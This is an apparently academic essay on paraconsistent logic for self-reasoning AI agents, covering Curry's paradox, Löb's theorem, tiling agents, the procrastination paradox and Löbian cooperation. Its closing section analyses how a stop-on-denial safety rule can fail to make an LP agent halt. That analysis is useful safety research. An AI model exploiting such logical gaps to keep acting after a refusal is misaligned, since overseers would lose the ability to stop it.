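Anyone who keeps the T-schema has to give up either detachment or contraction. LP's material conditional lacks detachment, so the argument stops at line 4. But the stronger conditional that Middelburg adds to LP allows both detachment and contraction, and if the files are not safe, C cannot have any truth value under it. A designer therefore cannot give an LP agent both that conditional and an unrestricted truth predicate.

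Field's conditional keeps detachment and gives up contraction. A simpler conditional, due to Łukasiewicz, shows how that is possible. "If A then B" has the value 1 if A's value is no higher than B's, and otherwise 1 minus the difference. When A is ½ and B is 0, "if A then B" is ½ but "if A, then if A then B" is 1, so contraction fails. If the files are not safe, C can have the value ½.

But this conditional has its own revenge problem. Take the sentence "if this sentence is true, then if this sentence is true, the files are safe". If its value were 0 or ½, the rule would make it 1, and if its value were 1, the rule would make it 0, so none of these values works. Adding the values ⅔ for the whole sentence and ⅓ for the conditional inside it solves this case, but a version with three nested conditions needs ¾, and every longer version needs further values. Field's full theory has infinitely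 many values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry's Paradox* lists gap theories from Kripke and Field and glut theories from Priest and Beall that contain Curry sentences without being trivial.

Priest suspects that arithmetic without contraction could not prove many of the standard results about numbers. He thinks giving up detachment is more promising, although it looks worse at first.

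### Changing the rules for using premises

Some logicians, who develop what are called substructural logics, blame the way arguments use premises rather than any connective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* gives a version of the argument that shows where they would intervene. Suppose that C is true. Then, by what C says, if C is true, the files are safe. But we have supposed that C is true, so the files are safe. We conclude that if C is true, the files are safe, and the rest follows as before. The reasoning uses its supposition twice, once to obtain the conditional and once to apply it, but the conclusion mentions it only once. In a logic without *structural* contraction, each listed premise can be used only once, so an argument that needs the supposition twice must list it twice.

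Beall and Julien Murzi recommended this approach because of a similar paradox about validity, which uses a sentence like "the argument from this sentence to 'the files are safe' is valid". They wanted one solution to both this and Curry's paradox, and argued that this requirement would rule out most existing theories with an unrestricted truth predicate. Field replies in *Disarming a Paradox of Validity* that such a radical change is unnecessary. It would also be inconvenient for an agent, which would have to count how often each proof uses each belief, including ordinary beliefs about servers.

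The other substructural option is to give up transitivity, the principle that valid arguments can be chained together. In strict-tolerant logic, an inference is valid if its conclusion has a value of at least ½ whenever all its premises have the value 1. Every classical inference is valid by this standard, even explosion. "L and not-L" is provable because its value is always ½. It also entails "the files are safe", because a premise that never has the value 1 entails everything. But these two valid steps can't be chained into a proof that the files are safe, since "the files are safe" may have the value 0.

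This is risky for an agent that stores conclusions and reasons from them later. The agent would have to record which beliefs meet only the lower standard and may not serve as premises. Lui argues that strict-tolerant logic nevertheless handles revenge better than LP. With an operator for "just true", it avoids triviality even when a revenge sentence and what it says entail each other, while LP does not. But Lui shows that strict-tolerant logic also becomes trivial if the sentence contains a name for itself, and programs can easily construct such sentences.

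### How can a glut theorist rule anything out?

Suppose a supervisor asks whether the old files are safe to delete, and the agent replies that they are not. If the agent reasons in LP, its answer doesn't rule out that they are also safe. Adding "and I mean *only* not safe" doesn't help, as we have seen. Critics call this the exclusion problem. If asserting not-A doesn't rule out A, it is unclear how a glut theorist can disagree with anyone.

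One reply is to rule out A by asserting "if A, then everything is true". If the conditional allows detachment, nobody can accept both this and A without accepting everything. But this is a strange claim to make about an ordinary falsehood, since a planner that ran by mistake would not make every sentence true. The reply also fails for some Curry sentences. Let C be "if C is true, then everything is true". To rule out C in this way, the agent would have to assert C itself, and everything would follow.

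Beall's shriek rules are more practical. A theorist who is confident that some subject contains no gluts adds a rule for that subject, such as "from 'the planner ran' and 'the planner did not run', infer everything". The rule makes only the chosen contradictions explosive and restores reasoning by elimination for the sentences involved. Because a shriek rule, unlike ∘, is not part of any sentence, the agent cannot negate it or put it inside a liar sentence. Beall's proof of triviality therefore doesn't apply to it.

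The risk is the same as with ∘, since one unexpected contradiction from a faulty monitoring routine would make the agent's whole theory trivial. A shriek rule is safer for arithmetic or for definitions the designers wrote.

Lui's own solution is that people who say "not A" in conversation normally convey that they don't accept A, even if the words don't entail it. That may explain how two dialetheists can disagree, but it doesn't help an agent decide what to conclude from its own stored beliefs.

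The remaining option is to treat rejection as a separate attitude. Rejecting A means ruling it out, which is different from accepting not-A. Priest takes this view, and it lets him explain disagreement simply, as one person accepting a claim that the other rejects. For an agent, the rejected sentences make up the second list. Two rules make the list useful. The agent must never accept and reject the same sentence, and if some accepted premises entail B, it must not reject B while it accepts them. An LP agent that accepts "A or B" and rejects A then cannot also reject B, because rejecting both would rule out "A or B". This is close to disjunctive syllogism, but it doesn't require the agent to accept B.

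The earlier revenge arguments don't apply to rejection because it is an act, not an operator in the agent's language, so "reject A" cannot be negated or appear inside a conditional. This protection lasts only while the agent cannot describe what it rejects, and an agent with a self-model can describe it.

### Alpha's paradox again

Most gap theorists follow the norm that if you ought to believe that a claim is indeterminate, you should reject both it and its negation. This sounds right for the liar. Caie shows that it undoes the gap theorist's solution for Alpha, on which it is indeterminate whether Alpha believes that β is true:

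1. Alpha has perfect access to its own beliefs, so it believes that this is indeterminate.
2. β is true exactly if Alpha does not believe that it is. So Alpha's evidence makes it certain that β's truth is indeterminate too.
3. By the norm, Alpha must reject the claim that β is true. If it does, then it does not believe it.
4. By perfect access, Alpha believes that it does not believe it. That makes it certain that β is true, so by Evidence Alpha must believe it after all.

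The argument doesn't use excluded middle, so the gap theorist can only reject one of the norms. Changing "reject" to "suspend judgement" or "have no attitude" doesn't help, because step 3 requires only that Alpha not believe the claim. A norm requiring Alpha to believe the claim would fail too, since Alpha would then know that β is not true. One could keep the norm for L and make an exception for β, but Caie finds no principled difference between them.

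His replacement norm is that if an agent ought to believe that a claim is indeterminate, it ought to be indeterminate whether the agent believes the claim. He reaches this by noticing that belief, suspended judgement, rejection and having no attitude appear to cover every possibility, yet each seems wrong for an indeterminate claim. He suggests that the mistake is to have any of them *determinately*. Alpha can then satisfy the new norm together with Consistency and Evidence.

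For gluts, Caie accepts the obvious norm that an agent should believe both a claim it ought to regard as a glut and that claim's negation, but he denies that failing to believe them is therefore prohibited. On the glut theorist's solution, Alpha ought both to believe and not to believe that β is true. If failing to do what you ought were always prohibited, Alpha would deserve criticism whatever it did, which violates Possibility. Caie therefore separates obligation from prohibition: an agent earns approval by doing what it ought to do, and criticism by doing what is prohibited. Alpha is not prohibited from believing that β is true, or from not believing it.

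He also tentatively proposes that when a claim is a glut, it should be both true and false that the agent believes it. Priest considered a related demand and worried that nobody could both believe and not believe the same thing. That worry seems justified for a program that stores its beliefs as a list, and such a program can't follow Caie's norm for gaps either.

Degrees of belief lead to a similar series of problems. Bowen advises the agent to suspend judgement, but this creates a problem with another sentence: "either my credence in this sentence is below 0.5 or I am suspending judgement about it". An agent that suspends judgement about this sentence can see that it is true. Bowen can deal with it by treating the agent's attitude as indeterminate, but a new sentence can mention that indeterminacy, and Bowen then has to add another level of indeterminacy. As with Field's operators, no single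 solution covers all the problems, although each one can be solved.

### A paradox about rejection itself

Brouwer (2014), in *A paradox of rejection*, gives a case that doesn't mention truth at all. Let R be the claim "I reject R". Brouwer assumes that nobody can rationally accept and reject the same claim, and makes three assumptions about an ideal, "transparent" agent:

- If it accepts that it has an attitude of acceptance or rejection to some claim, then it has that attitude.
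- If it has an attitude, it accepts that it has it.
- If it lacks an attitude, it rejects the claim that it has it.

If the agent accepts R, it accepts that it rejects R, so by the first assumption it does reject R, and it both accepts and rejects R. If it rejects R, then by the second assumption it accepts that it rejects R. That claim is R, so again it does both. If it neither accepts nor rejects R, then by the third assumption it rejects the claim that it rejects R. That claim is R, so it rejects R, and by the previous case it also accepts R.

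Glut theorists can't reply by letting the agent both accept and reject the same sentence. Acceptance and rejection have to exclude each other, or rejection would be no better than negation at expressing disagreement. Glut theorists therefore face a paradox about rejection, the notion they introduced to solve the exclusion problem, and their usual response to paradoxes doesn't work on it.

Caie's approach would make it indeterminate whether the agent rejects R. Brouwer responds with the sentence R\*, "I *determinately* reject R\*". If the agent's attitude to R\* is indeterminate, then it does not determinately reject R\*. A transparent agent should notice this and determinately reject the claim that it determinately rejects R\*. But that claim is R\*, so its attitude is determinate after all. A defender of Caie could say that it is indeterminate whether the agent's attitude is indeterminate.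 Brouwer replies that it is then at best indeterminate whether the agent is irrational, which is less than Caie originally promised.

Brouwer concludes that we should stop looking for a solution. Even ideal agents can't avoid some shortfall, because an agent with a view about R must either both accept and reject the same claim or be less than fully transparent. A shortfall the agent can't avoid is excusable, though Brouwer still counts it as irrational. The problem also doesn't have to spread. The argument that an agent that accepts and rejects R must not reject anything requires both explosion and the principle that whoever rejects a claim must accept its negation. Gap theorists already have reasons to deny that principle, and a paraconsistent agent's logic doesn't include explosion.

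We can choose which kind of shortfall a program has. Let R be the sentence "R is on my rejected list". The program can leave R off both lists. R is then false, and the program has failed to reject a falsehood about itself. This breaks Brouwer's third assumption for one sentence, but the two lists never conflict, and anyone who inspects them can see that R is false.

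## Can an agent that tolerates contradictions trust its own proofs?

A program can check its lists of accepted and rejected sentences one entry at a time, but it often has to rely on proofs it hasn't checked. The file-moving agent may find a note that an earlier run proved a step safe. It may also have to hand the job to a newer version of itself, whose proofs do not exist yet. In both cases it needs to infer "this step is safe" from "there is a proof that this step is safe".

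Let "Pr(A)" stand for "A is provable in the agent's system". To trust its own proofs, the agent needs the sentences of the form "if Pr(A), then A", which we call the trust schema. If the agent's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, every instance is true, but a consistent classical system still cannot prove most of them.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Martin Löb answered in 1955 with a more general theorem: if a system proves "if Pr(A), then A", it also proves A. Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to Pr(H), so the system proves "if Pr(H), then H", and therefore proves H.

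The theorem applies to any classical system with enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma and a provability predicate that meets three conditions:

- Necessitation: if the system proves A, it proves Pr(A).
- Distribution: it proves "if Pr(if A then B), then if Pr(A) then Pr(B)".
- Introspection: it proves "if Pr(A), then Pr(Pr(A))".

Let W be the sentence "if W is provable, then A". The proof below follows Priest's version in Inference. "Chaining" means inferring "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if B then C".

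| Line | The system proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If Pr(A), then A | assumption |
| 2 | W if and only if (if Pr(W), then A) | diagonal lemma |
| 3 | Pr(if W, then (if Pr(W), then A)) | 2, necessitation |
| 4 | If Pr(W), then Pr(if Pr(W), then A) | 3, distribution, detachment |
| 5 | If Pr(W), then (if Pr(Pr(W)), then Pr(A)) | 4, distribution, chaining |
| 6 | If Pr(W), then Pr(Pr(W)) | introspection |
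| 7 | If Pr(W), then Pr(A) | 5, 6, chaining, contraction |
| 8 | If Pr(W), then A | 7, 1, chaining |
| 9 | W | 2, 8, detachment |
| 10 | Pr(W) | 9, necessitation |
| 11 | A | 8, 10, detachment |

This is Curry's paradox with provability in place of truth. In a system with an unrestricted truth predicate, the counterpart of line 1 holds automatically, whereas here line 1 is an assumption. A system that could prove line 1 for every A would prove every sentence. No step uses explosion, so a designer cannot avoid the theorem just by removing that rule.

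If A is "0 = 1", line 1 means that the system does not prove 0 = 1, or in other words, that it is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

### Handing over to a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 what this means for an agent that builds or approves its own replacement. They called such agents tiling agents, because the design should repeat from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor. Suppose the file-moving agent acts only on proofs of safety and considers a successor that follows the same policy with the same axioms. It reasons:

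1. The successor will delete the old files only if it has proved that deleting them is safe.
2. So if it deletes them, "deleting them is safe" is provable.
3. So if it deletes them, deleting them is safe.

The agent can verify line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 3 needs the trust schema, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove the relevant instance only if it can already prove that deleting the files is safe. It could avoid the problem by working out all the successor's decisions in advance, but then it would hardly need a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the agent to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

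An agent with stronger axioms can prove that a weaker system is sound, so it could approve a successor that uses that system. But that successor could only approve one with a still weaker system, and repeated upgrades would make the agent worse at mathematics. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes research on this obstacle as a search for ways to reason about successors without inconsistency or conservatism.

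### Do ordinary logics of belief have the same problem?

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the obstacle also affects the standard modal logics of knowledge and belief. In S5 and S4, an agent knows only true things, and it knows that it knows them. S5 agents also know what they don't know. In KD45, the usual logic of belief, an agent's beliefs are consistent and it has full access to them. All three logics have counterparts of necessitation, distribution and introspection, so if we add a sentence like W, we can derive Löb's theorem for knowledge or belief.

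For knowledge, the agent ends up knowing everything. The logic contains the axiom "if the agent knows A, then A" for every statement A, so the agent knows this axiom by necessitation and therefore knows A by Löb's theorem. For belief, the logic proves that the agent doesn't believe a contradiction, and it follows trivially that if the agent believes a contradiction, the contradiction holds. The agent believes this conditional by necessitation, and therefore believes the contradiction by Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach says that a logic that fails this way "crashes", and calls such logics unsound.

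This result depends on adding the self-referential sentences, because all three logics are consistent without them. All the axioms of S5 hold in a model with one possible world, where the agent knows exactly what is true. If A is false in this model, W would have to be true exactly when it is not known, and so exactly when it is not true. No sentence in the model meets this condition, and S5 does not require such a sentence to exist.

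Ahrenbach argues for adding such sentences because people can understand them and because logicians already use a self-referential notion, common knowledge, which holds when a claim is true and everybody knows this very fact. The first is a good reason for a program that can write arithmetic about its own formulas. The second is weaker because knowing more can only help to make the sentence defining common knowledge true, while W contains "W is provable" as the condition of a conditional, where it works like a negated claim. The existence of common knowledge doesn't guarantee that sentences like W exist.

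Ahrenbach gives up introspection for belief and replaces it with a modest condition on belief. In the first of his two systems, an agent believes A only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows A. In the second, weaker system, it believes A only if what it *knows* doesn't rule this out. He proves that Löb's theorem can't be derived in either system.

However, both systems keep the axiom that knowledge is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. By Montague's theorem, they therefore become inconsistent once we add the knower sentence κ, "the agent does not know κ". Ahrenbach used the same kind of sentence against S5. The systems also don't let the file-moving agent trust its successor's proofs, because thinking that it *might* know each thing it believes is not enough for that trust.

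### Arithmetic in LP

*Paraconsistent Tiling Agents*, a very early draft from April 2015 by research forum contributor IAFF User 4, bases arithmetic on LP instead of classical logic. The resulting system, PA\*, proves the trust schema for all its own sentences (the draft calls this its T-schema, though it concerns provability and not truth). An agent that uses PA\* can therefore prove, for any sentence, that if a successor with the same axioms proves it, then it holds. The author argues that since LP doesn't make the system trivial, Löb's theorem must fail in PA\*.

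A commenter asked which step of Löb's proof fails, and the author offered two guesses. The first was that the sentence W might not exist in modal versions of LP, but this can't explain the failure in arithmetic, where the diagonal lemma guarantees that W exists. The second was that the problem is detachment, which is close to Priest's answer. Ordinary arithmetic uses the material conditional, "not-A or B", for which detachment fails in LP.

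The table shows this. Let W and Pr(W) be gluts, with the value b, and let A and Pr(A) be f. We can choose values for the remaining provability claims so that every line from 1 to 10 is designated, but line 11 is not. The final detachment is therefore invalid. Chaining is also invalid in LP, so lines 4, 5, 7 and 8 are unjustified too, even though they hold here. Contraction is still valid.

However, the file-moving agent also needs detachment, as Löb's proof does. Suppose the agent learns that its successor has proved that deleting the files is safe. The trust schema implies that the successor has no such proof or deleting the files is safe. To conclude that deletion is safe, the agent must eliminate the first option. LP doesn't allow that step, so the agent can conclude only that deletion is safe or that the claim about the successor's proof is contradictory.

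PA\* cannot treat all claims about proofs as consistent, even though a proof is a finite object that is either in a log or not. Let G be Gödel's sentence, "G is not provable". The trust schema for G is "G is not provable, or G". Both halves are the same, since G is the claim that G is not provable, so PA\* proves G. By necessitation it also proves that G is provable, which contradicts G.

A designer could still add one of Beall's shriek rules, which makes every contradiction about provability entail everything. Elimination would then work for claims about proofs, so the agent could use the trust schema. But the contradiction about G would make the whole theory trivial. An agent that reasons in LP can therefore have the full schema only if it sometimes can't act on it.

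### Would a better conditional help?

IAFF User 4 suggested that the conditional of another three-valued logic, RM3, might work. In RM3, "if A then B" has the value f when A's value is higher than B's, b when both are b, and t otherwise. This conditional does allow detachment, because if A and "if A then B" are both designated, B's value is at least as high as A's, so B is designated too.

Unfortunately, RM3 also allows contraction. If "if A then B" has the value f, then A is t or b, so "if A, then if A then B" is also f. Therefore, whenever "if A, then if A then B" holds, "if A then B" holds too. The same author had warned that any conditional with contraction is vulnerable to Curry's paradox, and this is true of RM3's conditional. If the files are not safe, the Curry sentence C, "if C is true, then the files are safe", again has no possible value, because the conditional is f when C is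 t or b, and t when C is f. An RM3 theory with an unrestricted truth predicate and this sentence is therefore trivial.

Löb's theorem can still be a problem for an agent that talks only about provability and has no truth predicate. RM3's conditional also allows chaining, so every step in the table is valid for it. If the arithmetic satisfies the three provability conditions with this conditional, the theorem holds and the full trust schema makes the theory trivial. The stronger conditional that Middelburg adds to LP has the same problem. A conditional without contraction, such as Field's, would block the proof at line 7 and still allow detachment. It is the most promising option in principle, though Priest suspects that arithmetic without contraction may lose many ordinary results.

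### Arithmetic that proves its own non-triviality

According to Inference, some arithmetics based on LP prove every truth about the whole numbers. Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't rule them out, because it shows only that a suitable theory is incomplete or inconsistent, and these arithmetics are inconsistent. They prove every instance of the trust schema, as well as both G and its negation.

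A small model shows how such a theory can avoid triviality. It keeps the numbers 0 to 9 as they are and merges all the numbers from 10 upwards into a single object. An equation is true if it holds for some of the numbers merged into its two sides, and false if it fails for some of them. "10 = 11" is true, because its two sides are the same object, and also false, because 10 and 11 are different numbers. "0 = 1" is only false. Merging can give a sentence a second truth value but never takes one away, so every ordinary truth of arithmetic still has a designated value.

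This theory has only eleven objects, so a computer can check whether any sentence holds in it. We can define "provable" as passing this check. The sentence "0 = 1" fails, so "0 = 1 is not provable" is an ordinary truth of arithmetic. The theory contains all such truths, and therefore proves that it isn't trivial. No consistent classical theory with enough arithmetic can prove the corresponding claim about itself.

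But the proof should not reassure anyone. Under any normal coding, the code numbers of "0 = 1" and "0 = 0" are both above 10, so in this theory they are the same object. Since "0 = 0" is provable, the theory also proves that "0 = 1" is provable. The instance "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" and its condition both hold, yet 0 = 1 is false and not also true. We know the theory isn't trivial because we can inspect its model from outside.

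A designer could keep the contradictions away from everyday sums by starting the merging at some enormous number instead. IAFF User 4 similarly remarked that almost everything of interest in PA\* is consistent. That may be true of statements about file sizes and server capacity, but an agent deciding whether to trust a successor has to reason about provability, and the contradiction about G remains wherever the merging starts.

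### The procrastination paradox

Even a consistent system can trust its successors too much. Suppose an agent's goal is that someone presses a button at some time, and that each day it may press the button or leave the job to the next day's version of itself. It leaves the job only if it can prove that the button will still get pressed. On the first day it reasons:

1. Tomorrow's version will press the button, or will leave it after proving that a later version will press it.
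2. Whatever tomorrow's version proves is true.
3. So the button will get pressed even if I leave it today.

The agent leaves the button for tomorrow, and tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, present this procrastination paradox and Löb's obstacle as two sides of one problem. In the model they study, simple approaches either let an agent put off an important task forever or stop it from justifying even clearly safe changes to itself.

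Each day's proof is valid, and the system can be consistent, because no particular day refutes "the button will get pressed" when there is always another day. But the system is unsound, because it proves something false. An LP agent without detachment couldn't get from line 2 to line 3, but only because it can't use its trust in tomorrow's version of itself. If a designer restores that ability, the agent can procrastinate too.

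In the forum discussion of the paraconsistent draft, *Tiling Agents*, a commenter asked when a PA\* proof that an action reaches the goal means that the action will actually reach it. The commenter wondered whether such proofs can be trusted for some class of sentences, and whether a PA\* agent does better than one using a classical system with an axiom asserting the system's own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, that classical system proves everything. The draft's author did not answer the question in the replies.

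A consistent classical system that includes basic arithmetic never proves a false Π1 sentence. A Π1 sentence has the form "every number n passes this test", where a computer can carry out the test for each n. "The world is never destroyed" has this form if a computer can in principle check whether the world has been destroyed by a given time. If a Π1 sentence is false, some number fails the test, and basic arithmetic can prove that it fails, so a system that also proved the sentence would be inconsistent. "The button will be pressed at some time" has a different form, and a consistent system can prove it even when it is false.

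Proof in a consistent system is good evidence that something bad will never happen, but not that something good eventually will. Proof in an inconsistent arithmetic is not good evidence of either, because the arithmetic may prove both that every number passes a test and that some number fails it. In the example with eleven objects, it even proves the simple but false equation "10 = 11". If an arithmetic contains every truth, then a sentence is true whenever its *negation* is not provable. But the agent has to establish that the negation is unprovable by checking what the theory proves, because the theory's own statement that it is unprovable may be a glut.

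### What can a classical agent have instead?

*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein's technical note from a December 2013 workshop, uses the distinction between avoiding and achieving. It describes theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, where each Tₙ is ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". Arithmetic can check the condition for any particular n, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But arithmetic cannot prove the condition for all n at once, since this would show that set theory is consistent. This limit keeps Löb's argument from making the theories inconsistent.

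An agent that uses Tₙ can therefore trust any statement of the form "this bad thing never happens" that a successor using Tₙ₊₁ proves. If standard set theory is consistent, all the theories are sound, and from some point on they all have the same mathematical strength by one standard measure. An earlier sequence by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff let an agent trust everything its successor proved. Its theories were consistent but unsound, and the first one falsely proved that set theory is inconsistent.

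*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives a still simpler rule. Program X accepts program Y as its successor if there is a proof in arithmetic that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. By construction, X can't lose in one step, so Y can't either. X therefore can't lose in two steps, and so on for any number of steps. X accepts a copy of itself under this rule, because no program can lose in fewer steps than itself. The argument assumes that arithmetic is sound, but X doesn't have to prove that. This rule, too, covers only goals of never losing.

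Another option is to replace truth with a weaker notion. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a predicate for "assertible", and the resulting system proves that whatever it proves is assertible. An agent can then act when it proves that success is assertible. But assertible sentences may be false. Weaver shows that if the underlying arithmetic is consistent but contains the false axiom that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The agent's endorsement of its own proofs is therefore only as reliable as the axioms its designers chose.

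### Trust as a matter of degree

Probabilities allow an agent to trust itself almost completely. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a principle of probabilistic reflection, under which an agent whose probability for A lies strictly between two numbers is certain that it does. They proved that some coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies this principle for every sentence A. For example, suppose β′ is the sentence "Alpha's credence that β′ is true is not above 0.9". If Alpha's credence were below 0.9, Alpha would be certain of this, and so certain that β′ is true. If it were above 0.9, Alpha would be certain that β′ is false. Both cases contradict the credence we assumed, so it must be exactly 0.9. Alpha can then know its credence to any finite precision, but it can't be certain whether that credence is above 0.9.

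This approach keeps classical logic and gives up only a tiny amount of self-knowledge, a much smaller loss than detachment. But the existence proof doesn't provide an algorithm, and an agent that trusts its successors in this way can still procrastinate.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, does supply an algorithm, though an extremely slow one. It treats probabilities as prices and adjusts them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Its probability for each theorem approaches 1. It also assigns increasingly high probability to its axioms yielding no contradiction within any given proof length, even though it can't prove that they never will. Its price for daily versions of β′ approaches 0.9. These guarantees concern the long run, not how reliable the agent is on the day it has to decide about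 the old files.

Recent work on self-improvement has mostly accepted approximate trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, drops exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) avoid proofs about proofs. They study agents that maximise expected utility, for which Löb's theorem is no obstacle, and ask when such an agent would have no reason to modify itself. One of their agents chooses a complete policy in advance. They assume that the world is "fair", meaning that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. The two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

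Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that fixes everything in advance never has to trust a later decision. A second agent chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose a button twice and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. To prove that this agent won't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such failures don't occur, and they call this assumption bold and unjustifiable.

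They then try a more specific assumption, that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a later choice to its own judgement as by fixing both choices now. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets this assumption hold only approximately. Any error in it carries over into the agent's preference for keeping its design, so the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns. These results concern whether an agent wants to keep its design, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs could satisfy them.

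### When Löb's theorem is useful

Löb's theorem also makes some kinds of trust possible, and an agent that uses LP may lose them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Suppose FairBot plays a copy of itself, and let A be "both programs cooperate". If A is provable, each program finds a proof and cooperates, so A is true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves A, and both programs cooperate.

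Real programs can't search forever, but the result still holds when the search is bounded. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded form of Löb's theorem for programs that check only proofs up to length k. Two copies of such a program cooperate for every sufficiently large k. Duclaux and colleagues have also checked Löbian cooperation by machine. Alternatively, a program can simulate its opponent and respond to what it does. The program has a small chance of acting without simulating, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Supporters of this method consider it more robust.

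Here the program can prove one instance of the trust schema without trusting its proofs in general, because its own code makes that instance true. If it reasoned in LP, it could still accept the instance, but it could no longer use Löb's theorem to derive A. LP would also remove FairBot's protection against defectors, which depends on a sound system never proving that a defector will cooperate. An inconsistent system might prove both that the opponent will cooperate and that it won't.

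## How can an agent act on beliefs that contradict each other?

An agent that acts on proofs can follow the rule of doing action *a* if it can prove that *a* achieves its goal G. In a consistent system, a proof that *a* achieves G rules out a proof that *a* achieves not-G, unless the system also proves that the agent won't do *a*. A paraconsistent agent may be able to prove both, and under this rule it acts on the proof that *a* achieves G without looking for a proof that *a* achieves not-G.

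For instance, the file-moving agent can use its two conflicting log entries to prove both that deleting the old files is safe and that it isn't. If its goal is to delete them safely, it deletes them despite its proof that doing so isn't safe.

### A stricter condition for acting

When IAFF User 4 presented the paraconsistent tiling agents, a commenter suggested the stricter condition that "*a* achieves G, and it is not the case that *a* achieves not-G". IAFF User 4 thought this might work, because it only requires "*a* achieves G" to be true and not false, and LP has that truth value. The commenter suspected that "consistently" would be hard to express in a paraconsistent logic.

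The commenter was right. Let "*a* achieves G" be the material conditional "not-*a* or G", and suppose that the agent does *a*, so *a* is t:

| G | *a* achieves G | *a* achieves not-G | It is not the case that *a* achieves not-G | Stricter condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | t | t |
| b | b | b | b | b |
| f | f | t | f | f |

In the middle row the stricter condition has the value b, which LP designates, so the condition holds in the case it should exclude, where "*a* achieves not-G" also holds. This happens because "it is not the case that not-*a* or not-G" is equivalent to "*a* and G", which makes the whole condition equivalent to "*a* and G" too. A proof of not-G does not prevent the agent from proving "*a* and G".

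Another difficulty is that this equivalence requires the agent to prove that it will do *a* before it does it. A classical agent can sometimes prove this with Löb's theorem, as FairBot does, but an LP agent can't rely on that theorem.

The stronger conditional that Middelburg adds to LP gives the same table. RM3's conditional does better, because "if *a* then G" is f when *a* is t and G is b, so the agent doesn't act. But if the agent's self-model predicts both that it will do *a* and that it won't, *a* may also be b. Every part of the condition is then b again, and the agent acts.

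No LP sentence can express that G is true and not also false, so the program that controls the agent has to check this. The program could search for proofs of G and of not-G, and act only if it finds a proof of G and no proof of not-G. In propositional LP, both searches always finish. In most systems of arithmetic, no general method can confirm that a proof doesn't exist, so the designer has to choose a time limit and accept that a longer search might have found a proof of not-G.

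### An agent that should stop

The same weakness can disable a safety rule. Suppose the designers give the agent the rule "either the plan is approved or I stop". A reviewer rejects the plan, and the agent stores "the plan is not approved". In classical logic, it follows that the agent stops.

In LP, an agent can't use disjunctive syllogism to derive "I stop" from "the plan is approved or I stop" and "the plan is not approved". The inference fails because LP allows "the plan is approved" to be a glut, meaning both true and false, while "I stop" is only false. LP allows this case even if no one has approved the plan, so the agent can't derive "I stop" even when the reviewer's refusal is the only report it has.

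K3 does allow the inference, so a K3 agent stops when it has only a refusal. If "the plan is approved" is a gap, however, so is "the plan is not approved", and the agent can assert neither. The rule can then be true only if "I stop" is true, so if the rule is true, the agent ought to stop. But the agent can't work this out from the rule alone, because the rule would also be true if someone had approved the plan.

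The designers could instead write "if the plan is not approved, I stop", using a conditional that allows detachment. Whenever the agent has a refusal, it can then conclude that it stops, even if it also has an approval. If it has neither, it still concludes nothing.

A default is safer: stop unless the store contains an approval and a search finds no denial. The table shows when each method makes the agent stop, assuming that it carries on if it can't derive "I stop":

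| Reports in the store | LP, "approved or I stop" | K3, same rule | LP with a detachable conditional | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | carries on | carries on | carries on | carries on |
| Denial only | carries on | stops | stops | stops |
| Both | carries on | can prove anything | stops | stops |
| Neither | carries on | carries on | carries on | stops |

The default works because it depends on which reports the agent has, which is an ordinary fact about its memory even when the reports conflict. The agent doesn't have to prove "I stop" or decide whether the plan is really approved.

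This approach has drawbacks, though. One mistaken denial halts the work, and anyone who can add a denial to the store can halt it deliberately. A search for the exact words "the plan is not approved" would miss a report that the reviewer rejected the plan, so the search itself requires some reasoning. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may also leave two incomplete copies, so the designers need to specify a state in which it can stop safely.

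### Credences that do not add up to 1

Agents can also weigh probabilities instead of looking for proofs, but ordinary probability theory assumes classical logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the theory's basic axioms give every tautology a probability of 1 and require the probability that one or the other of two incompatible claims is true to equal the sum of their probabilities. In classical logic, "A or not-A" is a tautology, and A and not-A are incompatible, so an agent's credences in A and not-A must sum to 1.

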